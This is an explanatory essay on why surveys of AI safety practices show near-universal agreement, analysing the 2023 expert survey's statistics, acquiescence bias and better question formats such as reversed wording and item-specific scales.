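# Why surveys on AI safety practices find near-universal agreement, and how to ask about tradeoffs

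## What the surveys asked and how much agreement they found

Surveys on AI safety practices ask whether companies that build advanced AI systems should try to reduce risk through particular policies, processes or organisational structures, such as an outside audit before release. Some researchers survey specialists in AI safety and AI policy, and others survey the general public. Regulators and standard-setting bodies are interested in the answers because a practice that already has broad support is easier to turn into a rule.

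The answers tend strongly toward agreement. In 2023, a panel of 51 specialists agreed, on average, with all 50 practices that researchers put to them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found a similar leaning among the public, with US voters preferring mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Such results can mean that nearly everyone holds the same considered view, but they can also come from how the questions are designed. Anyone who designs such a survey, or decides how much weight to give one, needs to be able to tell the difference.

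### Likert items, agreement rates and ceilings

The usual tool is the Likert item, a statement that respondents rate on an ordered scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It is named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the method in 1932. Most versions offer five or seven answers with a neutral one in the middle. Analysts then give each answer a number, for instance from -2 to 2, and take the average. The numbers are a convention that puts the answers in order, but the step from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" may differ in size from the step from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree".

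A simpler summary is the agreement rate, the share of respondents who choose "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree". It is easy to report and remember, but it doesn't show how strongly respondents agree.

An agreement ceiling occurs when answers cluster so near the top of the scale that researchers can't tell which items have more support than others. Similarly, when every student gets full marks on an exam, the teacher learns that they can all answer those questions but not which student is strongest.

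Four practices come up again and again in these surveys:

- In a pre-deployment risk assessment, the developer identifies and evaluates the risks of a powerful model before releasing it.
- A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether a model could do serious harm, for example by manipulating people or by helping someone to misuse it.
- In a third-party audit, outsiders examine a model or the company behind it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term for outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety and security practices.
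- Red teaming means having people attack a model, or try to make it misbehave, in order to find its weaknesses first.

### The 2023 survey of specialists

The main case is a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues ran it from 26 April to 8 May 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, to find out which practices already had broad support among specialists and which needed more work. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports the results.

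The researchers chose whom to invite rather than sampling at random. They picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then individuals within each organisation, and finally added some people outside these groups. They judged expertise by publications and role, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 responded, a rate of 55.4%, which is high for a survey of AI experts. About half of the respondents, 25, worked at "AGI labs", the researchers' term for companies with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks). They counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also included Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research.

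Nearly all of the 50 statements had the form "AGI labs should…", such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." The researchers drew them from practices that labs already followed or had announced, proposals in the literature, and conversations with colleagues. Respondents had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. They answered on a five-point scale from -2 to 2 or chose "I don't know".

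The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. People rated about 45 statements each on average, which leaves less than 15 seconds per statement, even without subtracting the time spent reading the definitions, giving their gender and sector, and answering an open question at the end. That may be enough for specialists who have thought about audits for years, but it is very little time for someone encountering a practice for the first time.

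The mean across all 50 statements was 1.39, a bit closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree". The average agreement rate was 85.2%. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements and strongly agreed with 28. Only 103 of the 2,285 ratings (4.5%) were disagreements. Seven statements had 98% agreement, which in a panel of this size means 50 people out of 51. The table lists the statements with the five highest and five lowest means.

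| Practice | Agreement rate | Disagree | "I don't know" | Mean (-2 to 2) | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.90 | 51 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 98.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.88 | 51 |
| Third-party model audits | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
| Safety restrictions on powerful models | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
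| Red teaming by outsiders | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.76 | 51 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.90 | 51 |
| Notify parties the model will harm | 55.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 0.89 | 36 |
| Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models | 59.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 0.72 | 39 |
| Avoid models far more capable than existing ones | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.64 | 37 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 | 38 |

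Agreement is close to its maximum for the practices in the top half of the table. Risk assessment and red teaming have the same agreement rate, and their means differ because of a few respondents: 47 strongly agreed with risk assessment and 42 with red teaming, and one strongly disagreed with red teaming. The data therefore give almost no basis for prioritising among the top practices, although *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' own summary of the results, suggested that US regulators and legislators could use the findings to prioritise among policies.

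Statements lower in the ranking drew less agreement, but not much outright opposition. "Notify other labs" was the only statement without majority support, and even there 16 people agreed and 5 disagreed. Its low agreement came mostly from the 11 people who chose the neutral answer and the 6 who said they did not know. A low mean also doesn't imply a high rate of disagreement. The statement that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe had an agreement rate of 84.3%, yet 7 of 51 people disagreed with it, a slightly larger share than disagreed with notifying other labs. "I don't know" answers count in the total used for the agreement rate but not in the mean, so an unfamiliar practice can have a low agreement rate and still have a respectable mean. A quarter of the panel said "I don't know" to enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling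 risk, and the authors suspected that many respondents had not heard of it.

Four of the five statements with the least agreement were among the 20 that respondents could skip. Between 12 and 15 of the 51 respondents skipped each of those four, so their views on them are unknown.

Respondents from the labs were the most favourable group, with a mean of 1.54, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. But they were less favourable to some of the more intrusive practices. On notifying a state actor before deployment, lab respondents averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5. On pausing development if dangerous capabilities appear, lab respondents averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9. Neither gap was statistically significant, and with groups this small, only a very large gap would be. These results are only a hint that support is weaker where a practice would constrain the respondent's own employer.

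All this dates from spring 2023, when OpenAI had announced that it planned to commission outside audits of its models and Schuett and colleagues could find no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. By December 2026, AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A survey that asked only whether labs should commission audits would now be asking about something they have already promised. The open questions are what the auditors may see and what happens when they object.

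### Whether the pattern recurs in later surveys

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the 2023 survey's approach of asking AI safety specialists about a long list of developers' practices. The nearest successor, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), covered 27 measures and also had experts choose among them. In more recent surveys, which partly overlap with the 2023 one, agreement with general statements appears high but less clustered at the top of the scale.

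*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether they agreed or disagreed with a set of statements. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks, and the result held across safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time. A clear majority favored taking safety seriously, but 77% is well below 98%, and neither statement is about anything a developer would have to do.

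National security practitioners came closer to unanimity in 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It describes a "broad mandate for guardrails" but low confidence that institutions could deliver them. *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news article on the survey, reports that 93% supported some form of regulation and 85% wanted oversight before models reach advanced capability thresholds. The respondents were experts in defence, intelligence and diplomacy more than in AI safety, and the figures concern oversight and regulation in general, not the individual practices of a developer. "Some form of regulation" is also very broad, which makes it easy to support.

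The same people were far from unanimous on other questions. They estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 15% to 75%. When asked whether operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it "depends entirely on implementation".

Forecasting questions split foreign policy experts too. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports on a Council on Foreign Relations survey about the world in 2035. About 46% of respondents expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay in a few hands, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. They agreed more on some other points. For example, only 5% thought that domestic institutions would keep up with AI. Experts therefore don't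 agree about everything to do with AI. It is harder to say whether the near-unanimity of 2023 came from the survey's subject or its format, because these surveys differ in respondents, subject and question style all at once.

### What could produce such a result

At least six things could lie behind an average agreement rate of 85%, and they can operate together.

- The respondents may really agree. It would be odd if many specialists thought that a company should release a powerful model without first assessing its risks.
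- Some people agree with a statement whatever it says, a tendency known as acquiescence bias. In the 2023 survey, agreeing always meant endorsing a practice, so a person who ticked "agree" out of habit left the same record as a convinced supporter.
- Vague wording lets each reader supply a version that he or she likes. Few people will oppose "appropriate" safety restrictions. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract phrasing raised agreement, though they regarded the outcome as a feature and not a bug.
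- The statements put no price on the practices. Nobody had to say whether an outside audit would still be a good idea if it delayed a release by three months.
- Respondents could endorse as many practices as they liked. They could strongly agree with all 50, and when the authors asked what was missing from the list, they proposed another 50.
- The choice of items and respondents may have settled much of the outcome in advance. Some of the statements described what labs were already doing or planning, and about half of the panel worked at labs. The authors acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew, and that those who chose to respond may have differed from those who did not. A reviewer for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, raised the same worry in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025):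 safety-minded people may have been over-represented.

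## Reading a near-unanimous result

When 50 out of 51 people agree with a statement, only some of the conclusions that seem to follow are justified. The 2023 survey of specialists is a good example because Schuett and colleagues published how many people chose each answer to each statement, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

### What 50 out of 51 establishes

Fifty people agreed that labs should commission third-party model audits, and one somewhat disagreed. How far could that 98% be from the true share among specialists, just by chance in who was sampled?

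The textbook margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed share and n the number of people. With p = 0.980 and n = 51, it gives a range from 94.2% to 101.8%. A share can't exceed 100%, so the formula has clearly broken down, as it tends to near either end of the scale. The Wilson interval is a standard repair. It contains every true share under which the observed result would not be surprising, and its limits are

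(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For 50 out of 51, the interval is centred on 94.7% with a margin of 5.0 points, so it runs from about 90% to 99.7%. Support could be nearly total, or one in ten specialists might not agree. Nobody disagreed with pre-deployment risk assessment, but when none of n respondents disagree, the true rate of disagreement can still be as high as about 3/n. With 51 respondents that is about 6%, or 30 people in a field of 500 specialists.

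Both calculations assume a random sample, which this survey did not have. A cruder calculation avoids that assumption by considering the two extreme cases for the 41 invited people who didn't respond. If all 41 had rejected audits, support would be 54% (50 of 92), and if all 41 had accepted them, it would be 99%. Neither extreme is likely, but even the lower figure is a majority of the invited group. These figures give no information about specialists who weren't invited.

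The counts also show that at least 86% of the panel agreed with all seven of the statements that reached 98% agreement. Each statement had exactly one person who did not agree, so even if those were seven different people, the other 44 must have agreed with all seven. This is a stronger finding than any single 98%, because it shows that largely the same people supported all seven practices.

The format also allowed dissent. On the same five-point scale, in the same sitting, only 42% agreed with notifying other labs before deployment. A habit of agreeing with any statement may have raised all the figures, but it can't explain why some were so much higher than others. The results therefore support one claim well: few of these respondents object in principle to risk assessments, capability evaluations, audits, safety restrictions or red teaming.

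### Why the top of the list has no usable order

The five highest means lie between 1.76 and 1.90 on a scale with a maximum of 2. Means that close to the maximum leave very little room for answers to differ.

Every answer x is between −2 and 2, so x² and its average are at most 4. The variance, which measures how widely the answers spread, equals the average of x² minus m², where m is the mean. It therefore can't exceed 4 − m² = (2 − m)(2 + m). At a mean of 0, the limit is 4, which a panel would reach if half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. At a mean of 1.9, the limit is 0.1 × 3.9 = 0.39.

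| Statement | Mean | Largest possible variance | Observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Red teaming by outsiders | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| No open-sourcing unless shown to be safe | 1.25 | 2.44 | 1.19 |
| Avoid models far more capable than existing ones | 0.64 | 3.59 | 1.36 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 3.81 | 0.96 |

The last column is a better measure of disagreement than the mean. By this measure too, the panel is more divided on open-sourcing than on notifying other labs. Answers on risk assessment have almost no spread, so we can learn almost nothing from a respondent's answer about how that person differs from the others.

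The scale's ceiling shrinks both the variance and the gaps between items. Someone who thinks risk assessment is indispensable and red teaming merely a very good idea may well choose "strongly agree" for both. The small variance does make the mean more precise, and the standard error for risk assessment is only 0.05, but extra precision can't recover a difference that isn't in the answers.

Of the 51 people, 47 gave the top answer to risk assessment, which ranked first, and 42 gave it to red teaming, which ranked fifth. At least 38 must have given it to both (47 + 42 − 51), so the order of the two practices depends on 13 people at most. The difference would look most systematic if five people gave the top answer only to risk assessment and nobody gave it only to red teaming. Even then, if each of the five was equally likely to lean either way, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would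 be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. That is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and this is the widest gap among the top five practices.

A single respondent can also change the ranking. If the one person who strongly disagreed with red teaming had strongly agreed instead, its mean would rise from 1.76 to 1.84, moving it from fifth place to third, past audits and safety restrictions, which are exactly tied at 1.80. That person may have had a good reason or may have misread the scale, and a ranking that depends on which of these is true is a poor basis for policy.

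Switching to the median doesn't help. The median answer is "strongly agree" for 33 of the 50 statements, so all 33 would tie for first.

### Whether legislators can use it to set priorities

Schuett and colleagues are partly right that legislators could use the findings to set priorities across the whole list, though the numbers alone rule this out for the items at the top. The Wilson interval for notifying other labs runs from 28% to 58%, far below the 90% to 99.7% for audits. A legislator can safely conclude that a duty to notify competitors has less support among specialists than a duty to commission audits.

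Respondents said whether labs should adopt each practice, not which practices matter most or should come first. A modest practice that nobody could object to will score higher on such a question than an important one with difficult consequences. For example, having a plan for security incidents has a mean of 1.74, and pausing development when sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear has a mean of 1.61. The plan is easier to agree with, but it would be very strange to conclude that specialists consider it more important than the pause.

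The statements also gave no dates, and the authors noted that some respondents may have read them as "now" and others as "as we approach AGI". Two people who both strongly agreed could therefore want the practice adopted at very different times.

Even if labs should follow a practice, the law shouldn't necessarily require it. A respondent could consistently want every lab to hire a chief risk officer and oppose a law requiring it. The paper describes a four-step path in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators turn the standards into law. According to the paper, the survey mainly supports the second step, though it could inform the later ones.

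Two of the other uses suggested in the paper hold up better because they don't require the statements to be ranked. A lab can check the 50 statements for practices it hasn't adopted, and someone drafting a bill can use them as a list of candidate provisions.

### Whether lab staff really agreed more

The survey's only significant difference between groups was the higher average agreement among lab staff. Schuett and colleagues summarize this as "experts closest to the technology" showing the highest average agreement. There are good reasons to doubt this result, which would be important if it held because it would mean that the people who have to work under the practices support them most.

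The first problem is that the paper reports a Mann–Whitney U statistic of 325,295, when the maximum would be 325 with one score per person. The test pairs every member of one group with every member of the other. U is the number of pairs in which the first group's member has the higher score, with a tie counting as half, so it can't be larger than the total number of pairs. With 25 lab respondents and 13 academics, that total is 25 × 13 = 325.

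A number that large is only possible if the researchers entered each rating as a separate observation, so that one person counted up to 50 times. Even this doesn't explain the U reported for the comparison with civil society, which also had 13 respondents. If everyone had rated all 50 statements, there would have been 1,250 lab ratings and 650 civil society ratings, which make 812,500 pairs, but the reported U is 1,106,715. Either that figure or the stated group sizes must be wrong.

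Pooling ratings makes a difference look far more certain than it is, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. Some people often choose "strongly agree" and others never do. If, for illustration, any two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, then 45 ratings from one person would tell us about as much about the group's average as five ratings from five different people. The test behind the reported p-value of less than 0.001 counts them as 45 independent ratings. The paper warns that its groups were small and that readers should interpret any significance accordingly, but the warning doesn't correct this error in the test.

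The paper's appendix lists each group's mean for each statement, but averaging those means does not produce the reported result.

| Group | Reported mean | Average of all 50 item means | 30 compulsory statements | 20 optional statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI labs | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Academia | 1.16 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.22 |
| Civil society | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.17 |

On these figures, academics agreed slightly more than lab staff overall and clearly more on the statements that everyone had to answer. Part of the mismatch might come from how people who ticked several sectors were sorted, since the appendix counts 11 academics and the main text counts 13. That can't explain the figure for labs, because both count 25 lab staff. Weighting each statement by the number of lab respondents who rated it only moves the lab average to 1.44.

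Lab staff agreed more than the other groups only on the optional statements. Between 15 and 22 of the 25 lab respondents rated each of these, but only 11 to 14 of the 22 people in the appendix's comparison group did. Many people in the other groups skipped these statements, and nobody knows how they would have answered.

If lab staff really were more favourable, closeness to the technology would be just one possible reason. They might have approved of things their employers already did. They might have wanted the industry to look responsible, although the survey was anonymous. Or the researchers might have invited the most safety-minded people at each lab and a more mixed group elsewhere. Most of the lab respondents may also have worked at one company. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 12 listed a lab as their affiliation, and 11 of those were at Google DeepMind.

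The lack of significant differences on single statements is also weak evidence that the groups agree. With 50 tests, the survey's correction for multiple comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.001. Lab staff were less keen than others on pausing dangerous development and keener on letting other labs' researchers scrutinise their models (1.22 against 0.25). Each gap is about two and a half standard errors, roughly enough for p = 0.01 if it were the only comparison. Gaps of that size don't establish that the groups differ, but they aren't evidence of agreement either, and they deserve a follow-up with more people.

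A sound version of the overall test would give each respondent one score, the mean over the 30 compulsory statements, and compare the 25 scores in one group with the 13 in the other. Only the authors could run it, because they withheld the sector data to protect anonymity.

### How the choice of statements and people shaped the result

The Unjournal published two evaluations of the paper in May 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both evaluators rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy and for discussions of AI safety. They also disclose that the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest.

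The criticisms are about what the agreement means. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) quotes the first evaluator's view that the items mostly capture "agreement in principle" and don't make respondents face the tradeoffs of real governance, such as a delayed release. This seems right, and it is consistent with the arithmetic. The survey can show that hardly anyone rejects audits in principle, but it doesn't measure what respondents would give up to have them.

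The second evaluator worried that labs may, to some extent, have been endorsing their own practices and plans, since some of the statements were drawn from them. The paper's discussion allows a rough check. Schuett and colleagues found that at least some labs were already doing or developing risk assessments, capability evaluations, red teaming and monitoring of deployed systems. They found no public sign that any lab had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. The mean scores for the first four practices average 1.82, compared with 1.35 for the other three.

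That pattern could arise because people agree more with familiar practices, or because labs started with the most obviously sensible ones. Seven statements are too few to separate the two explanations, and outside audits don't fit neatly into either, since they had a mean of 1.80 when only OpenAI had announced plans for them. Reinstein and Pacchiardi also relay a suggestion that would help, which is to state a rule for which practices go on the list. A designer could go further by recording the origin of every statement in advance and including some that a reasonable specialist would reject. Every source of statements for the 2023 list would mainly supply ideas that somebody already liked.

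Another quoted criticism is that the results don't support the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. This is only half fair. The ratings show what respondents thought labs should do, not what labs were doing. But the authors also looked for public information about the labs' practices, and they based their claim about a gap on that search, so a sceptical reader should examine the search rather than the survey.

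The first evaluator worried that the panel leaned towards safety, partly because over 40% of respondents worked at labs. (The 43.9% in the paper's table is a share of all the sectors respondents ticked; the share of respondents is 49%.) Lab employment is an odd sign of such a lean, since lab staff also have commercial reasons to resist costly practices. The paper's description of its search for people with a track record in AGI safety and governance is more direct evidence.

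For the top five practices, the balance between labs, academia and civil society hardly matters. Each group's mean was at least 1.64 on all five, so no reweighting of the groups could bring a mean below that. The people who could change these results are outside the panel. Schuett and colleagues suggested that future surveys include safety engineers, researchers who study organisations, and practitioners from aviation and nuclear power. Surveying product managers and engineers with no connection to safety work would be another useful test, since they would bear much of the burden of a delayed release.

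## Checking whether respondents agree with any statement put to them

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, and a broader panel would not help much with that. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) refers to more than a hundred studies of this tendency, known as acquiescence bias. *Tipping scales*, a research news article from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, reports that about 10% of respondents are yea-sayers. Nearly all the evidence comes from the general public, so it does not by itself show how much the bias matters among AI specialists.

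### Why people agree without weighing the statement

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations, each with some evidence. The simplest is politeness, since some people are agreeable by temperament and avoid friction even when answering a questionnaire. Another is deference, where respondents assume that the researcher believes the statement and agree because the researcher seems to know better.

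The remaining explanation is satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with little thought instead of working out one's own view. People tend to look for reasons a claim is true before they look for reasons it is false, so someone who stops early has usually found only reasons to agree. Given the claim that labs should commission outside audits, most people will think at once that outsiders may catch what insiders miss. Objections, such as leaks of confidential information or a shortage of competent auditors, take longer to come to mind.

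These explanations imply different patterns of agreement. Polite people should agree more than others on every topic, while deference should be greatest where the researcher has much higher status than the respondent. Satisficing should increase when respondents are tired or the subject is unfamiliar. A survey designer can look for satisficing by showing each person the statements in a random order and checking whether agreement rises towards the end.

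In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, an earlier draft of the research, Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005) suggested that people may acquiesce mostly when they have no opinion. If so, a better question would lead them to answer at random instead of agreeing, but it wouldn't reveal their real view, because they don't have one.

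### The reversed-wording test

A researcher can measure the bias with a split-ballot experiment, in which a random half of the sample gets a statement and the other half gets its opposite. If people answer only according to their views, the share who agree with the statement should equal the share who disagree with its opposite.

Suppose that a share a of respondents agree with anything, and that a share s of everyone else supports the statement. Agreement with the statement, A, and agreement with its opposite, B, are then

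A = a + (1 − a)s

B = a + (1 − a)(1 − s)

Adding the two lines gives A + B = 1 + a, so

a = A + B − 1, and s = (A − a)/(1 − a).

For example, if 90% of one half (A) agree that labs should commission audits and 30% of the other half (B) agree with the opposite, the two figures add up to 120%, so 20% of respondents (a) agree with any statement. True support among the rest is (90 − 20)/80, or 87.5%. If the scale has a neutral answer or "I don't know", A + B − 1 gives too low a value for a. The safer formula is a = A − D, where D is the share who disagree with the opposite statement.

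This calculation assumes, among other things, that the two halves are alike, which random assignment achieves only on average. In a panel of 51, the 95% margin of error on that 20% would be about 21 points, making the result nearly worthless. With 1,000 people in each half, it would be about 3.4 points. A small panel can do better by reversing a different random half of the statements for each person and averaging over all the statements. With 20 statements, the margin for the panel of 51 would fall to about 5 points if the errors on different statements were independent.

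The two statements must also be real opposites. "Labs need not commission audits" is closer to the opposite of "labs should commission audits" than "labs should not commission audits" is. A person who thinks each lab may decide for itself will reject both the "should" and the "should not" statements, and that hides some acquiescence.

The check also depends on respondents noticing the reversal. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer cite an experiment by Eifermann in which people got 35% of true-or-false judgments wrong when the sentence contained "not", compared with 2% for affirmative sentences. Such errors are a particular problem when support is nearly unanimous. If true support is 90%, nobody acquiesces and one respondent in ten misses the "not", then 18% will agree with the reversed statement instead of 10%. The formula will then give 8% acquiescence when the true figure is zero. Wording the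 opposite statement without a negation, as in "It is responsible to deploy a powerful model that only the lab itself has examined", reduces this risk.

Finally, some respondents may disagree with every statement. The formula then gives the share of yea-sayers minus the share of naysayers, so a result of zero could mean that the two groups are equally large.

Many researchers skip the estimate and average the two versions. In the example, 90% agreed with the statement and at most 70% rejected its opposite, so the average is 80% rather than the estimated 87.5%. The two figures differ because averaging counts the yea-sayers as if half of them supported audits. Saris and colleagues object that there is no reason to place these people in the middle. Because nobody knows what they think, a careful report would give both figures.

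### What happened when researchers reversed the statements

Hill and Roberts used this design in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected 2025). They gave members of the public in the United States and China either a political claim or its negation, for instance that Pope Francis had, or had not, endorsed Donald Trump. Acquiescence raised the estimated share of people who held false or conspiratorial beliefs by up to 50%.

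One of their items resembles the statements in AI safety surveys because it concerns what somebody should do. In the American sample, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed that candidates "need not" accept it. By the formula above, 28% of respondents would agree with anything. That estimate is probably too high, since some people may have read "need not" as a claim about the law, but the gap shows how much agreement with an apparently settled norm can depend on wording.

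The correction concerned an error in how the analysis handled education. The survey company had entered −3105 for 14 of 2,055 respondents whose education level was missing, and the analysis treated that number as a real position on an eight-step scale. Those values were so extreme that they largely determined the result. Without them, the link between education and acquiescence reversed, and people with more education seemed to acquiesce more. Hill and Roberts's main findings still held after the correction.

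Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*) had found the error. They also doubted the new result because it contradicted decades of research. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment on the same online platform, Lucid (now part of Cint), and on Bovitz, a panel with better quality control.

| Sample | Respondents analysed | Average acquiescence | Change per step of education |
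|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid, 2020 | 1,400 | 14.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Bovitz, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points (not significant) |

The puzzling link between education and agreement appeared again on Lucid/Cint but disappeared on the better platform. Cruz and colleagues attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Someone who clicks through a survey for money may falsely claim a postgraduate degree and then agree with everything. A weak version of the link remained even among Lucid/Cint respondents who had passed every attention check.

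Anyone judging a public poll on AI safety should therefore check where the respondents came from. More than half of the acquiescence measured on the cheaper platform may reflect low-quality respondents rather than a general human tendency, though 5 points remained on the better panel. The danger is probably greatest when a survey recruits "AI experts" from a paid online panel without checking their expertise, since real experts are rare and false claims could easily outnumber true ones.

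No single correction will suit every survey. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) covers 160 tests and reports that the size of the bias varies with the sample and the subject, and that the bias can distort or even reverse the relationship between two attitudes. For example, supporters of audits may seem to support red teaming too, only because respondents who tend to agree with any statement agreed with both.

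### Asking for the answer directly

A designer can also replace agree/disagree questions with item-specific ones, whose answer options name what is being measured, such as how often, how much or how soon. For example, a survey can ask how often doctors discuss treatment with patients, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always", instead of asking whether people agree that doctors usually do so.

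The agree/disagree version is harder to answer than it looks. A respondent has to recognize that the question is about frequency, judge how often doctors discuss treatment, compare that judgement with "usually", and convert the difference into a degree of agreement. Disagreement is also ambiguous. The one specialist who disagreed in 2023 that labs should commission audits before deployment may think audits are useless, that they should happen earlier, or that a government should commission them.

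Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, a series of interviews with representative samples of the public. Each respondent answered the same questions in two formats, about an hour apart, and randomly assigned groups got different combinations of formats. The researchers used the correlations between answers to estimate the quality of each question. Quality, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion itself rather than from random error or a person's habits in using the scale.

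| Subject | Countries | Item-specific | Agree/disagree or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two items) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.20 with "rarely", 0.37–0.40 with "usually" |
| Respondent's own job | 10 | 0.80 | 0.58–0.64 (a "true" scale) |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.44–0.47 |

The advantage is large and appears in almost every country. Adding answer options to the agree/disagree scale lowered its quality, which fell in the last experiment from 0.44–0.47 with five options to 0.21–0.32 with eleven. These results are a good reason not to add options when nearly all respondents agree.

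Some of the gap may have other causes. On immigration, the item-specific question asked how many people the country should let in, while the agree-disagree question asked whether it should let in more. Someone content with a high level of immigration could answer "many" to the first and "disagree" to the second. Timing also mattered, since the same item-specific question scored 0.85–0.89 in the main interview but only 0.76–0.77 when respondents answered it again later. The table therefore uses the later figures for that experiment.

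There was also one clear failure, on a third doctor item, which asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. The item-specific question scored only 0.21 and the "usually" version 0.48. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know what doctors were hiding. A better format can't fix that, and a question about the inner workings of an AI company could easily have the same problem.

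*Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study to compare item-specific and agree/disagree questions about political efficacy, the sense that one can influence politics. The item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. Either the agree/disagree format did little harm in this case, or the item-specific format did not fix the problem.

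In *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 64 people to answer either agree/disagree or item-specific questions. The agree/disagree scale was more reliable and neither was more valid, though people seemed to think harder about the item-specific questions. But someone who agrees with everything answers consistently, so acquiescence can make a set of questions look more reliable than it is. Dykema and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuru and Pasek on Facebook use that fits this explanation. Correcting for response habits lowered the estimated reliability of the agree/disagree questions but not of the item-specific ones.

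Saris and colleagues have more evidence, from many countries and several subjects, while the contrary results come from one political topic and one small study. *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*, a 2022 review by Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, recommends item-specific questions for most purposes. That seems right for AI safety surveys, even if the format removes less bias than its supporters hope, because knowing how often specialists want audits is more useful than knowing that they agree with having audits.

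### How far the problem reaches specialists

The 2023 survey had no reversed statements, so nobody can calculate what share of its panel would agree with any statement, but one item sets an upper limit. Only 16 of the 38 people who answered it agreed that labs should notify other labs before deployment. Anyone who agrees with every statement must be among those 16, so such people make up at most 42% of those who answered the item.

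The other 13 members of the panel skipped the item. For the whole panel, the best upper limit comes from enterprise risk management, which everyone had to rate and 29 of 51 people (57%) supported. Both limits are far above the roughly 10% typical of the public, so they don't show that acquiescence was rare. Schuett and colleagues posted the ratings online. If the file keeps each person's ratings together, anyone could count how many people agreed with every statement they rated. Even that count would be an upper limit, because some people may sincerely support everything on the list.

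Even respondents who agree with every statement would hardly change the results at the top of the list. The next table gives s for three of the statements, assuming that 10% or 20% of those who answered agree with anything.

| Labs should… | Reported agreement | Among the rest, if a = 10% | Among the rest, if a = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| commission third-party model audits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
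| notify a state actor before deployment | 72.5% | 69.4% | 65.6% |
| notify other labs before deployment | 42.1% | 35.7% | 27.6% |

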